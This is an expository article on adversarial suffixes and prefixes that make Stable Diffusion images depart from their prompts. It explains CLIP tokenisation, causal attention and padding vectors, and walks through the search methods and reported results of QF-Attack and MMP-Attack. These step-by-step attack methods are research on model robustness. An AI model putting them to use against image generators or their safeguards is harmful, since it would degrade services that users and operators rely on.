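# Adversarial suffixes and prefixes in text-to-image diffusion models

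## How a prompt becomes an image, and where added tokens act

A text-to-image model generates an image from a written description, called the prompt. An adversarial suffix is a short string added to the end of the prompt to make the image depart from it, and an adversarial prefix is added to the beginning. The string consists of characters or tokens. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the software splits every prompt into them. The string usually looks like random characters or a few unrelated words. An attacker finds it by scoring many candidates and keeping the best. An effective string can make a request for a bicycle produce an image with no bicycle.

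Most of the research concerns Stable Diffusion, a family of diffusion models, which make an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. Anyone can download Stable Diffusion and inspect how it works. It had more than ten million users within two months of its release, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field. Researchers often test version 1.4, which is now old, and later versions changed some of the parts that matter for these attacks.

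The idea that strings meaningless to people can steer an image model predates the search methods for Stable Diffusion. Daras and Dimakis had noticed that gibberish lettering inside images from OpenAI's DALL-E 2 sometimes worked as a prompt. One such string produced pictures of birds. Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, suspected that this happened because the software splits the string into pieces, some of which also begin the Latin names of bird families. He then built such words on purpose, including "Uccoisegeljaros", which combines fragments of the Italian, French, German and Spanish words for birds and made DALL-E 2 draw birds.

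Millière's made-up words only partly transferred to other models. One that produced butterflies in DALL-E 2 produced mushrooms in DALL-E mini, which is built differently, while another mixture of the same source words produced butterflies in both. Millière composed the words by hand, showed sample images but no success rates, and did not test Stable Diffusion. His words also replaced an object's name, whereas a suffix has to work against a prompt that still names the object. But his explanation, that a string's effect depends on how the software splits and encodes it regardless of how a person reads it, also applies to the later attacks.

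### From words to vectors

The *stable-diffusion-v1-4* repository from CompVis, the research group that published the early versions of Stable Diffusion, includes separate folders for a tokeniser, a text encoder, a denoising network, an image autoencoder and a safety checker. A prompt such as "a photo of a car" passes through the tokeniser first.

The tokeniser and the text encoder both come from CLIP, a pair of networks trained at OpenAI on 400 million images with their captions (Radford, Kim and colleagues, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). The tokeniser converts the text to lower case and splits it into vocabulary entries, each with a unique numeric ID (*Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, 2021). It keeps common words whole and breaks rare ones into pieces, so this prompt becomes five tokens. The CLIP paper gives the vocabulary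 size as 49,152, but the software in general use has 49,408 entries, including a start token and an end-of-text token (Hugging Face documentation, *CLIP*).

Every prompt then has to fill exactly 77 positions. The start token takes the first, the five words take the next five, and the end-of-text token takes the seventh. The tokeniser fills the remaining 70 with padding, which in version 1.4 is the end-of-text token repeated. Much of a suffix's effect comes through these 70 positions.

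The encoder then looks up each token in a table that has one row of numbers per vocabulary entry. Each row has 768 numbers, according to a configuration file for the version 1.4 encoder on Hugging Face. The encoder adds a second vector that depends only on the token's position, so the two occurrences of "a" in the prompt start from the same row but enter the network as different vectors.

The text encoder proper is a transformer, a stack of twelve layers in which each position's vector takes in weighted portions of the vectors at other positions. Its output, the text embedding, is again 77 vectors of 768 numbers, or 59,136 numbers in all. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, which also covers version 1.4, the image generator receives all 77 vectors, not a condensed version.

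CLIP itself does use a condensed version. For each caption it takes the vector at the end-of-text position, transforms it once more and treats the result as the meaning of the caption. A second network does the same for images. During training Radford and colleagues pushed the vectors of matching images and captions together and those of mismatched pairs apart, and their measure of closeness was cosine similarity:

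cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and both vectors have length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the products cancel and the similarity is 0. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1, although one is twice as long, because only direction counts. The lowest possible value is −1, for vectors in opposite directions.

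Most of the attacks rely on this number because it lets an attacker check, without looking at an image, whether a changed prompt has moved away from the original or towards something else. It is also used to grade the results, by comparing the finished image with the caption. Those scores are far below 1 even without an attack. *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion* (Zhuang, Zhang and Liu, 2023) measured an average of 0.277 between ordinary prompts and the images that Stable Diffusion version 1.4 generated from them.

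### From vectors to a picture

The image starts as random noise determined by a seed number. Stable Diffusion runs the whole process in a compressed space to save computation, following *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). Its autoencoder shrinks height and width by a factor of eight and keeps four numbers per location, so an image of 512 by 512 pixels corresponds to a 64 by 64 grid, or 16,384 numbers instead of 786,432.

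At each step the denoising network, a convolutional network of the type known as a UNet, predicts the noise in the grid, and the sampler removes part of it. CompVis used 50 such steps in its own evaluation. The text enters through cross-attention, at several layers of the network and at every step:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Each location in the grid supplies a query vector (a row of Q). Each of the 77 text vectors supplies a key (K) and a value (V), and d is the length of the query and key vectors. The better a key matches a query, the higher its score. The softmax function turns the 77 scores into weights that add up to one, and the location receives the weighted average of the values.

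The network makes its prediction twice per step, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt. The sampler then exaggerates the difference, a technique that goes by the name of classifier-free guidance:

final prediction = empty + α × (prompt − empty)

CompVis sets α to 7.5 in its example code, so any change an added string makes to the prediction with the prompt is multiplied by 7.5. After the last step, the autoencoder's decoder turns the grid into pixels in a single pass.

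### What position changes

It matters whether a string comes before or after the prompt because CLIP's text encoder uses causal attention, meaning that the output vector for a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Radford and colleagues report masked self-attention in the encoder, and *TextBoost* (2024) explains how this limits what each vector depends on. *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) and *Scaling Language-Image Pre-training via Masking* (2022) describe the encoder in the same way.

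Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder, which has a causal mask. The latent diffusion paper is misleading on this point, because Rombach and colleagues conditioned their own text-to-image model with a transformer that has no mask. Radford and colleagues included the mask in CLIP so that they could start from a pretrained language model or add a language-modelling task, but left both for future work. *Scaling Language-Image Pre-training via Masking* dropped the mask, along with CLIP's tokeniser and its 77-token length, and reported only marginal differences.

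We can work out the exact consequence for added tokens by counting positions. Suppose the attacker adds five tokens to "a photo of a car".

| Positions | Prompt alone | Five-token suffix | Five-token prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start token | start token | start token |
| 1–5 | a photo of a car | a photo of a car | added tokens |
| 6–10 | end-of-text, then padding | added tokens | a photo of a car |
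| 11 | padding | end-of-text | end-of-text |
| 12–76 | padding | padding | padding |
| Output vectors open to change | – | 71 of 77 | 76 of 77 |

No suffix can change the vector for "car". A five-token prefix does change it, because "car" moves to a new position and its vector takes in information from the new tokens. Every other vector after the start token changes too. A prefix can directly exploit the leakage that *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)* (2024) describes in ordinary prompts. In "a cat and a dog", information about the cat ends up in the vector for "dog", and the later word can lose some of its identity.

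A suffix can make the car disappear in two ways. One is by competing for weight in cross-attention, where the weights at each image location add up to one. Suppose there are only three text vectors, the first for "car", and their keys score 2, 0 and 0 against a location's query. The "car" vector gets 79 per cent of the weight. If an added token raises the third score to 2, the "car" vector's share drops to 47 per cent, so the location draws on it less even though that vector has not changed.

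The other route, probably the more important one, is through the end-of-text and padding vectors. These come last, so they carry information from the entire prompt, including the suffix. *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* points out that CLIP's encoder lacks the second mask that many language networks use to keep padding empty of content. All 70 filler positions in the example therefore carry information about the car.

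The image generator relies heavily on the end-of-text vectors. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) compared their influence with that of the word vectors across 3,000 pairs of prompts, 2,000 of them built from a template, and found that the end-of-text vectors had more influence. The start token comes before every word, so it holds no information about the prompt. *STEDiff* (2026) reports that even one end-of-text vector is enough to produce an image similar to the original. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) examines why the model sometimes reproduces training images, and its attention maps also show high weights on the end-of-text vector and the padding next to it. None of these papers set out to study adversarial suffixes, but their findings help explain how a suffix that cannot change the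 vector for "car" can still remove the car from the image.

The mask determines which vectors the added tokens can change, but not how much the image will change. A prefix can change five more vectors than a suffix of the same length, the ones for the prompt's own words, but this does not guarantee a stronger attack. CLIP is also not very sensitive to word order. *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks* (Shahgir, Kong and colleagues, 2023) bases one of its search methods on earlier findings that CLIP treats a sentence almost as an unordered bag of words.

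This account does not carry over unchanged to other models. Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses OpenCLIP, a retrained encoder of the same design, with a separate padding token. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* finds that its padding vectors form a cluster apart from the end-of-text vector, whereas in version 1.4 the two coincide. A string found on one version therefore acts on a different arrangement of vectors in the other. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX process text and image together through joint attention, and according to *Padding Tone* (2025), their padding positions carry information during diffusion even where the text encoder puts none there.

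### Why the search is hard

Image classifiers are easier to attack than text-to-image models because pixel values can change gradually. An attacker can compute the direction in which the classifier's error grows fastest, change the pixels slightly in that direction and repeat. A prompt can't be adjusted this way because the codebook has separate rows for words such as "car" and "truck", and a vector halfway between two rows corresponds to no text that anybody could type. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multi-modal Vulnerability of Diffusion Models*, describe the attacker's task as a combinatorial problem that is non-differentiable and often NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently.

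Testing every possible string of added tokens is infeasible. With five free positions and 49,408 possible tokens for each, there are 49,408⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, strings (Shahgir and colleagues give the rounder figure of 10²⁴). At a million strings per second, testing them all would take about nine billion years. Filling the positions one at a time with the best available token takes little computation but is unreliable, because a token's value depends on its neighbours. Under causal attention, each added token alters the vectors of all the tokens after it.

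Attackers therefore look for a good string rather than the best one. Some methods compute gradients as if tokens could vary continuously. They use the gradients to suggest which token swaps to try, or to adjust the token vectors freely before replacing each with the nearest real token. Other methods use no gradients and evolve a set of candidates, mutating the better ones over many rounds. Any of these methods can give different results on different runs. One success in ten runs is enough to find a working string, but a failed search does not prove that none exists.

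### What the attacker knows and wants

Studies differ in how much of the model they assume the attacker can inspect. In a white-box attack, the attacker can inspect the whole model, including its weights, and so can trace a token's effect all the way to the image. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit prompts and look at the results, as any customer can. Zhuang and colleagues assume full access to the text encoder but none to the image generator. This could fairly be called a grey-box attack, though Zhang and colleagues classify it as white-box.

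The grey-box assumption is easy to meet for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Its developers used a published CLIP encoder without changing it, so anyone can run an exact copy of that encoder without using Stable Diffusion itself. The assumption is harder to meet for later versions. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) presents a larger successor with a second text encoder, and someone who knows only one of the two encoders knows only part of what reaches the image generator.

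An attack is query-free if it never runs the victim's image generator during the search. This saves a lot of computation because scoring a candidate takes one pass through a small text network, while generating an image takes dozens of passes through a large one. However, the attacker optimises a proxy for the image and learns only after the search whether the image changed as intended.

Attackers can have different goals for the same prompt. Given "a car beside a brick wall", an untargeted attack succeeds whenever the image no longer matches the prompt. Targeted erasure removes the car and keeps the wall. Targeted replacement puts a chosen object, such as a boat, in place of the car, but papers differ on what should happen to the rest of the image. Yang and colleagues want an image that contains the new object and is otherwise unrelated to the original prompt, while Shahgir and colleagues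 want to replace one object and keep the scene, as when a backpack in a forest becomes a cabin in a forest. Zhang and colleagues reserve the word "targeted" for attacks that get forbidden content past a model's safeguards.

Those safeguards act at different points along the route the car prompt took. A prompt filter checks the text before it reaches the encoder and can block the request. Concept removal changes the model's weights or its sampling to stop it generating a certain kind of content, even when the prompt gets past the filter. An image checker examines the decoded output, and version 1.4 includes one in its safety-checker folder.

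## Five added characters: the query-free attack on the text encoder

Five characters at the end of a prompt can change what the image shows, and an attacker can find them without generating any images. Zhuang and colleagues presented this result in 2023 at a workshop of the computer vision conference CVPR. Later papers call their method QF-Attack, after "query-free". It has an untargeted version, which pushes the image away from the prompt in any direction, and a targeted version, which tries to erase one object and leave the rest unchanged.

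### Moving the embedding away from the prompt

Let x be the original prompt, x′ the same prompt with five characters added, and τ the text encoder. The untargeted attack looks for the x′ that gives

min cos(τ(x), τ(x′))

Without any added characters, the two embeddings are identical and their similarity is 1. The search minimises this similarity, regardless of the direction in which the embedding moves. If the prompt is "a photo of a car", a string that moves the embedding towards boats scores the same as one that moves it towards nothing recognisable, provided the angle from the original embedding is the same.

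The attacker doesn't need to generate images because the prompt affects the image generator only through the text embedding. Two prompts with the same embedding would produce the same image from the same seed, so an added string can change the image only by changing the embedding. But a large change in the embedding may still leave the car in the picture, and the attack relies on this being uncommon.

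Judging candidate strings by their embeddings takes far less computation than judging them by the images they produce. At CompVis' setting of 50 steps, with two predictions per step, one image takes 100 passes through the denoising network, so judging 1,000 candidates by ten images each would take a million passes. Using embeddings takes 1,000 passes through the much smaller text encoder, plus one for the original prompt.

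The formula doesn't specify whether τ(x) is the full set of 77 vectors that Stable Diffusion uses or the single condensed vector that CLIP uses to compare captions with images. The official code repository, *QF-Attack*, relies on the transformers library, whose CLIP text encoder returns both, so knowing the encoder isn't enough to tell which one τ(x) is.

The choice affects how far a suffix can lower the similarity. With the full set, the causal mask prevents a suffix from changing six of the 77 vectors for "a photo of a car". If all 77 vectors had the same length and the suffix turned each of the other 71 at right angles to its old direction, the similarity would be 6/77, or 0.08. For a prompt of 40 tokens, the same calculation gives 41/77, or 0.53. The condensed vector has no such fixed part because it comes from the end-of-text position, after the suffix. But the image generator never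 receives the condensed vector, so a search based on it would target the image less directly.

*Verify Claimed Text-to-Image Models via Boundary-Aware Prompt Optimization* (2026) reuses the objective to check whether an online service runs the image model it claims to run. Its method also lowers the cosine similarity with a suffix, but it compares the concepts in the generated images as well and records the round of the search in which they first change. The embedding drifts gradually over many rounds, whereas the image's content changes at a particular round. QF-Attack has no such check, so the attacker cannot tell during the search whether the content has changed.

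### Three ways to search

A keyboard offers 95 printable characters, including the space, which gives about 7.7 billion possible strings of five. CLIP's tokeniser converts capitals to lower case, leaving 69 distinct characters and about 1.6 billion distinct strings. That is far fewer than the roughly 10²³ combinations of five tokens, but testing them all for a single prompt would still take 18 days at 1,000 strings per second. Zhuang and colleagues tried three shortcuts.

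Greedy search fills the five positions one at a time. The attacker tries every permitted character in the first position, computes the similarity for each and keeps the character with the lowest similarity. The attacker then repeats this for the second position with the first one fixed, and so on. With 69 permitted characters, the whole search takes 345 evaluations.

Greedy search is weak here because it never revises a choice, even though each character's effect depends on the others. If the first three choices are "c", "a" and "r", the tokeniser produces the token "c" after the first step, "ca" after the second and "car" after the third. Each new character replaces the previous token with a different one, which has its own row in the encoder's table. The best first character may therefore be a poor start for a string of five.

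Projected gradient descent is a standard way of attacking image classifiers. To use it on text, the attacker has to treat characters as if they could be blended. In a common version, each position holds a mixture, such as 60 per cent "k" and 40 per cent "7", and the encoder receives the matching blend of vectors. At each step the attacker computes how a small change in each share would affect the similarity, then shifts the shares in the direction that lowers it. The shift can produce negative shares or a total other than one, so the attacker then moves the shares to the nearest valid mixture, which is the "projection" in the name. At the end the attacker has to choose a single real character for each position, and the resulting string can lower the similarity less than the blend did.

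A genetic algorithm works with a pool of complete strings. In each step, the attacker scores every string, keeps those with the lowest similarity and makes new ones from them, usually by replacing a character at random or joining the beginning of one string to the end of another. Because every candidate is made of real characters, each score applies to something a person could type. A good combination can also survive even if none of its characters looked promising alone.

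Greedy search and the genetic algorithm need only the text encoder's output, while projected gradient descent also needs the encoder's gradients, and therefore its weights. This partly explains why other papers describe QF-Attack differently. Zhang and colleagues present it as a gradient attack, and Yang and colleagues present it as a genetic algorithm. A third paper lists the greedy and genetic versions as "query-based" attacks, although they query only the text encoder.

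### Erasing one object

The untargeted objective lowers overall similarity, so it can't select which object to erase. When the goal is to erase only the car from "a car beside a brick wall", it might remove the wall instead. Zhuang and colleagues therefore compare only the dimensions (individual numbers) of the embedding that respond to the unwanted object, which they call "steerable key dimensions".

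To find them, the attacker writes n pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they mention the object. For the car, one pair could be "a park bench and a car" and "a park bench", and another "an old bridge and a car" and "an old bridge". The attacker embeds both sentences with the text encoder and subtracts the embedding of the sentence without the car from that of the sentence with it. The difference, dᵢ for pair i, shows how adding the car changes the embedding.

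Any single difference also reflects the rest of the sentence. A car next to a bench may shift some numbers that a car next to a bridge does not. The attacker therefore looks for dimensions that move the same way in every scene, using a vote on the signs:

vote for dimension j = |sign(d₁ⱼ) + sign(d₂ⱼ) + … + sign(dₙⱼ)| / n

Each sign is +1 if the number rose when the car appeared, −1 if it fell and 0 if it stayed the same. If the vote exceeds a threshold, the dimension gets a 1 in the mask, a list of ones and zeros as long as the embedding. Zhuang and colleagues used ten pairs and a threshold of 0.9.

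| Dimension | Pairs in which it rises | Pairs in which it falls | Vote | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 1.0 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 0.0 | 0 |

One pair with the opposite sign is enough to exclude a dimension, because it cancels another pair's sign as well as failing to add its own. Unless some differences are exactly zero, all ten signs have to agree. If the signs were random, each of the other nine would have an even chance of matching the first, so all ten would agree in one of every 2⁹, or 512, dimensions on average.

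That test is stricter for a short embedding than for a long one. Chance alone would put one or two dimensions in the mask for a condensed vector of 768 numbers, and could put in about 115 for the full set of 59,136.

Agreement across ten pairs also doesn't prove that a dimension concerns cars. Every pair in the example adds the word "and" and makes the sentence longer, so a dimension that responds to length would pass the vote too. A second set of pairs that adds a dog instead of a car would help separate the two effects. The vote also doesn't account for the size of the change, so a dimension that always moves by a tiny amount passes as easily as one that always moves a lot.

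With the mask m in hand, the attacker runs the same search on a new objective:

min cos(m ⊙ τ(x), m ⊙ τ(x′))

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, which sets every dimension outside the mask to zero. For example, suppose an embedding has four numbers, the mask keeps the first two, and the search compares three candidates.

| Prompt | Embedding | Similarity on all four numbers | Similarity on the masked two |
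|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1, 3, 3) | 1 | 1 |
| Candidate P | (−1, 2, 3, 3) | 0.78 | 0 |
| Candidate Q | (2, 1, −3, 3) | 0.22 | 1 |
| Candidate R | (−1, 2, −3, 3) | 0 | 0 |

The untargeted objective ranks Q above P, even though Q leaves the two "car" numbers unchanged. The masked objective correctly ranks P above Q, but it gives P and R the same score, even though R also changes the other two numbers. It neither rewards nor penalises changes to the rest of the scene, so whether the brick wall stays in the image depends on which strings the search happens to find. An attacker who wanted to keep the wall could add a second term that rewards similarity outside the mask, but would then have to balance the two terms.

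### How far the scores fell

Zhuang and colleagues tested the attack on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 20 prompts, generating ten images for each. They measured the average CLIP score, which is the cosine similarity between image and prompt. The average was 0.277 for the unmodified prompts and 0.271 with five random characters added. Choosing the characters by greedy search lowered it to 0.255, by projected gradient descent to 0.226, and by the genetic algorithm to 0.203.

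The random baseline is the most useful control here because it separates the effect of the search from the effect of adding any characters at all. Random characters account for only 0.006 of the 0.074 by which the genetic algorithm lowered the score, so most of the drop comes from the search. The genetic algorithm also did better than the gradient-based method, probably because that method relies on blended characters, which are a poor guide to real ones.

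These scores are hard to interpret on their own, but Yang and colleagues provide a reference point. They generated ordinary images of one object with the same version of Stable Diffusion, scored them against a caption for a different object, and got an average of 0.200. The genetic algorithm's 0.203 is almost the same, which suggests that the typical attacked image matched its prompt about as poorly as a picture of the wrong object would. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different prompts.

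Very different success rates can also produce the same average score. Suppose a failed attack leaves the score at 0.277. If a successful attack lowers it to 0.200, an average of 0.203 means that 96 per cent of the images changed. If a successful attack lowers it to 0.150, the same average means that 58 per cent changed. Zhuang and colleagues report no success rate that would distinguish these cases, and CLIP's scoring of images is itself fallible.

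For targeted erasure, the average score was 0.229 without the attack and 0.186 with it. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that the attack can remove the chosen content "without causing much change in untargeted image content". The lower score is evidence of removal, but it cannot also show that the rest of the image changed little, and the evidence for that is the sample images. A fuller test would run an object detector on every image and count separately how often the car disappears and how often the wall remains.

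### The WALL-E check

A string can also lower the similarity simply because it names something. Adding the word "robot" to "a photo of a car" would change both the embedding and the image, but nobody would take this as a sign of a fault in the model. The objective does not distinguish such a string from a meaningless one.

Zhuang and colleagues tested whether one of their results came from an accidental word, "WALL-E", the name of the robot in the 2008 animated film. The name has six characters, so a five-character string could at most have contained part of it or something close to it.

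Resemblance to a name is difficult to judge by eye because the tokeniser doesn't keep the name whole. It converts "WALL-E" to lower case and splits it into "wall", the hyphen and "e". A fragment can have an effect even where a person sees no word, as Millière's made-up names for birds had shown. The check is sensible, but it covers only one string. Finding out how often accidental words contribute would require examining all the strings in the same way, for instance by generating images from each string without the prompt and looking for a recurring object.

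### A rerun on a thousand objects

The 200 images amount to only 20 separate tests of each search method, because the ten images for each prompt share one string. Xia, Dai and colleagues (2025) used a much larger sample in *CAHS-Attack*, where they ran QF-Attack as a baseline for their own method, also on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their short prompts had the form "A photo of" followed by one of the 1,000 object classes in ImageNet, a standard image collection. They also used longer, more varied prompts that earlier researchers had generated with ChatGPT. They generated 50,000 images for each evaluation.

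| CLIP score | Zhuang and colleagues, 20 prompts | Xia and colleagues, short prompts | Xia and colleagues, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.277 | 0.279 | 0.318 |
| Random characters | 0.271 | – | – |
| Greedy search | 0.255 | 0.276 | 0.313 |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.226 | 0.263 | 0.325 |
| Genetic algorithm | 0.203 | 0.257 | 0.318 |

On the short prompts, the three methods rank in the same order as before, but their effects are much smaller. The genetic algorithm lowers the score by 0.022, less than a third of the original drop. On the long prompts, the genetic algorithm does not change the score, and projected gradient descent raises it slightly.

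These figures need some caution because Xia and colleagues stood to benefit from a weak baseline, and they do not state how many characters they allowed QF-Attack to add or how long they let it search. They also credit projected gradient descent to both Zhuang and colleagues and a second paper, so their version may differ from the original. Still, they got figures very close to those for the genetic version of QF-Attack when they used only the part of their own method that searches for a three-character suffix. The score fell to 0.259 on short prompts and rose to 0.323 on long ones.

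Xia and colleagues attribute the resistance of long prompts to their richer context and redundancy. The causal mask may also contribute, because it prevents the suffix from affecting the vectors before it. A longer prompt puts more of the 77 vectors before the suffix and leaves fewer filler positions after it.

Other experiments in the paper show how much the position of the change matters. Changing three characters inside the prompt, instead of adding any, lowered the score to 0.163 on short prompts and 0.256 on long ones. One example turns "bicycle" into "bic)cle". Such an edit damages the object's name, so the encoder no longer receives the tokens that stand for it. A suffix has to leave the name intact, which makes the task harder. The complete method, which edits three characters and then adds three more, reached 0.149 on short prompts. Replacing the searched suffix with three hash signs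 still gave 0.160, so the edits inside the prompt accounted for nearly all of the drop.

The rerun also tests the attack's assumption that a change in the embedding is a good stand-in for a change in the image. On short prompts, the genetic algorithm reduced the text similarity to 0.600 and the CLIP score to 0.257. Another baseline, Auto-Attack, reduced the text similarity further, to 0.522, but its CLIP score was higher, at 0.269. On long prompts, the genetic algorithm reduced the text similarity to 0.797, but the CLIP score didn't change. The embedding is somewhat informative about the image, but a lower text similarity doesn't reliably mean that the image matches the prompt less well.

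### Where the weakness lies

Zhuang and colleagues trace the vulnerability of text-to-image models to the text encoder's lack of robustness, as do Xia and colleagues. Their results show that access to the encoder is enough to find strings that change the image, but the encoder may not be the root of the problem. Every change to a prompt passes through the encoder, so any text attack would make the encoder look responsible. The image generator might also be at fault if its output changes too much when embeddings differ from those in its training data. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train several image generators on the same encoder and check whether the same strings make all of them fail.

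The original experiments used only Stable Diffusion 1.4, so they don't show whether the attack works on other versions. Yang and colleagues adapted QF-Attack to replace one object with another, a harder task than it was made for. It succeeded in 14.2 per cent of images on version 1.4 and 5.5 per cent on version 2.1, which has a different text encoder.

Zhuang and colleagues did not test any safety filter either. Their attack makes ordinary requests fail, and a user who asks for a car and gets something else will notice. In their 2024 survey, Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the attack as evidence about robustness, meaning whether the model still draws what a slightly damaged prompt asks for. They note that an added noise word is easy to detect, but they found little work on making models cope with such noise, and the existing methods for improving robustness handled it poorly.

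## Suffixes guided by text and image features together

Yang and colleagues designed MMP-Attack (short for "multi-modal priors") to replace one object in an image with another. For example, it adds four words to "a photo of car" so that the image shows a bird and no car. QF-Attack compares text only with other text, while MMP-Attack also compares it with a picture. Neither attack runs the image generator. MMP-Attack needs CLIP's image encoder as well as its text encoder, but anyone can download the two together.

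### Prompts group by sentence, images by subject

The method grew out of an observation about 400 prompts, which Yang and colleagues made by asking ChatGPT for 100 sentence templates and filling each one with "cat", "dog", "person" and "bird". For example, one template gave "a cat is sitting on a bench in a park" and the same sentence with each of the other subjects. They embedded every prompt with the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, generated an image from it, and embedded the image with CLIP's image encoder. They then plotted each set of embeddings with t-SNE, which arranges long vectors in two dimensions so that close neighbours stay together.

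The four subjects form separate clusters on the image map but are mixed together on the text map. The text features are quite orderly when sorted by template, as the published distances between some of the prompts show. Yang and colleagues call these features "chaotic", but the map only looks that way because its colours mark the subject.

| Pair of prompts | Text distance | Image distance |
|---|---|---|
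| Cat on a bench, dog on a bench | 0.2 | 21.6 |
| Cat on a bench, bird on a bench | 1.3 | 39.9 |
| Cat on a bench, cat behind a curtain | 13.0 | 1.3 |
| Bird on a bench, bird behind a curtain | 13.4 | 10.9 |

Yang and colleagues give these distances for twelve prompts, made from three templates and four subjects. In text, prompts with the same template are at most 1.8 apart, and prompts with different templates are at least 7.3 apart. In images, prompts with the same subject are at most 10.9 apart, and prompts with different subjects are at least 11.8 apart.

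These distances seem to have been measured on the flat t-SNE maps and not between the embeddings themselves, so their sizes should be treated with caution. For the four bench prompts, the image distances are 21.6 between cat and dog, 26.8 between cat and person, 26.0 between dog and person, 39.9 between cat and bird, and 25.1 between dog and bird. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, person and bird could then be anywhere from 21.4 to about 51 apart. On a flat surface, only those two extremes are possible, and the published distance is 21.4. Since t-SNE preserves neighbours much better than distances, the table is decent evidence that the prompts group in this way, but not of how much closer one pair is than another.

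This grouping occurs because the text encoder has to represent all the words, whereas an image encoder mostly picks up the main object in the picture. Replacing "cat" with "dog" changes one word in ten, while replacing the bench with a curtain changes most of the sentence.

An attacker who wants an image of a bird might use the caption "a photo of bird" as the target. The original prompt, "a photo of car", shares three of its four words with that caption, so their text embeddings may be close before the search begins, even though the prompt still produces a car. A suffix can then bring the two embeddings closer without making a bird more likely.

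CLIP's training gives another reason to distrust comparisons between two texts. Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues (2025), in *Cross the Gap*, point out that the training only controls how similar images are to captions, not how similar captions are to each other. Suppose two captions describe the same image and each has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with it, which puts each caption vector about 73 degrees from the image vector. The two caption vectors could coincide, with a similarity of 1, or lie on opposite sides of the image vector, with a similarity of −0.82, and the captions would match the image equally well in both cases.

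Mistretta and colleagues tested the consequences by converting one side of a comparison from text to image or from image to text. To compare two texts, they adjusted artificial image patches until the image encoder's output matched the first text, then compared that output with the second text. These conversions improved text-to-text and image-to-image search across more than fifteen datasets. Performance fell when they turned an image-to-text task into a comparison within one medium. They didn't study image generation, but their results support comparing an attacked prompt with a picture.

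### Two targets and the weight between them

MMP-Attack gives the search two targets. For a bird, the first is the text embedding of "a photo of bird", and the second is the image embedding of a reference picture of a bird. Let v be the embedding of the full prompt, including the suffix. The attack looks for the suffix with the highest value of

score = cos(v, v_image) + λ · cos(v, v_text)

where λ is the weight on the text target. Yang and colleagues set it to 0.1 by default.

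Here v has to be CLIP's condensed vector, because only that vector is comparable with an image embedding.

The score has no term that pushes the prompt away from the car, so if the car disappears, that is a side effect of moving the embedding towards the bird. The score also has no term that preserves the rest of the scene, which fits the stated goal of an image unrelated to the original prompt.

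The weight matters when the two targets disagree. Here are two invented candidates:

| Candidate | Image cosine | Text cosine | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.86 |

Candidate A is close to the target caption but matches the picture of a bird poorly. Candidate B matches the picture better and the caption less well. The search ranks B higher at a weight of 0.1 and A higher at a weight of 1, and the order changes at 0.2.

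On Stable Diffusion 1.4, Yang and colleagues tried eight weights between 0 and 1 for the caption's guidance. Very small weights performed about as well as the image target alone. The success rate rose as the weight approached 0.1 and dropped rapidly above that. They conclude that the image target contributes more than the caption.

However, the two cosines have different scales, so a weight of 0.1 on the text cosine does not make the picture count ten times as much as the caption. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) reports that, in one standard image collection, the average similarity is about 0.3 between items of the same medium and about zero between images and captions. These levels vary with the set-up. In Yang and colleagues' main test, the attack raised the similarity between the generated images and the target caption by only 0.065, from 0.200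 to 0.265. If the text cosine rises by 0.3, a weight of 0.1 means that it adds 0.03 to the search score, which is not negligible next to a change of about 0.065.

Changing the weight changes which suffix the search selects, but an attacker can't use it to control how much of the car disappears from the image.

### Searching with gradients while keeping real words

MMP-Attack uses straight-through estimation to optimize real tokens with gradients. It keeps a freely adjustable vector for each of the four positions, and at every step it replaces each vector with the nearest row of the encoder's token table, so the encoder receives only real tokens.

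The replacement causes a difficulty of its own. If a free vector moves slightly, the nearest token usually stays the same, so the score doesn't change and the true gradient is zero. Straight-through estimation works around this by feeding the encoder

z + stop(w − z)

Here z is the free vector, w is the vector of the nearest real token, and "stop" makes the software treat the bracket as a constant when it computes gradients. The two z terms cancel, so the encoder receives exactly w. The gradient then passes to z as if w had not replaced it.

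Suppose each token were represented by one number, with token P at 0 and token Q at 1. The free value starts at 0, and the gradient at P moves it up by 0.2 per step. After two steps it is at 0.4. P is still the nearest token, so the score hasn't changed. The third step takes it to 0.6, where Q is nearest, and the encoder now receives Q.

Q may be worse than P, because the gradient describes what happens very close to P and Q is some distance away. The algorithm therefore keeps the best-scoring suffix it has found and returns that one at the end. Yang and colleagues ran 10,000 steps for each pair of objects, which took about six minutes on one Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card.

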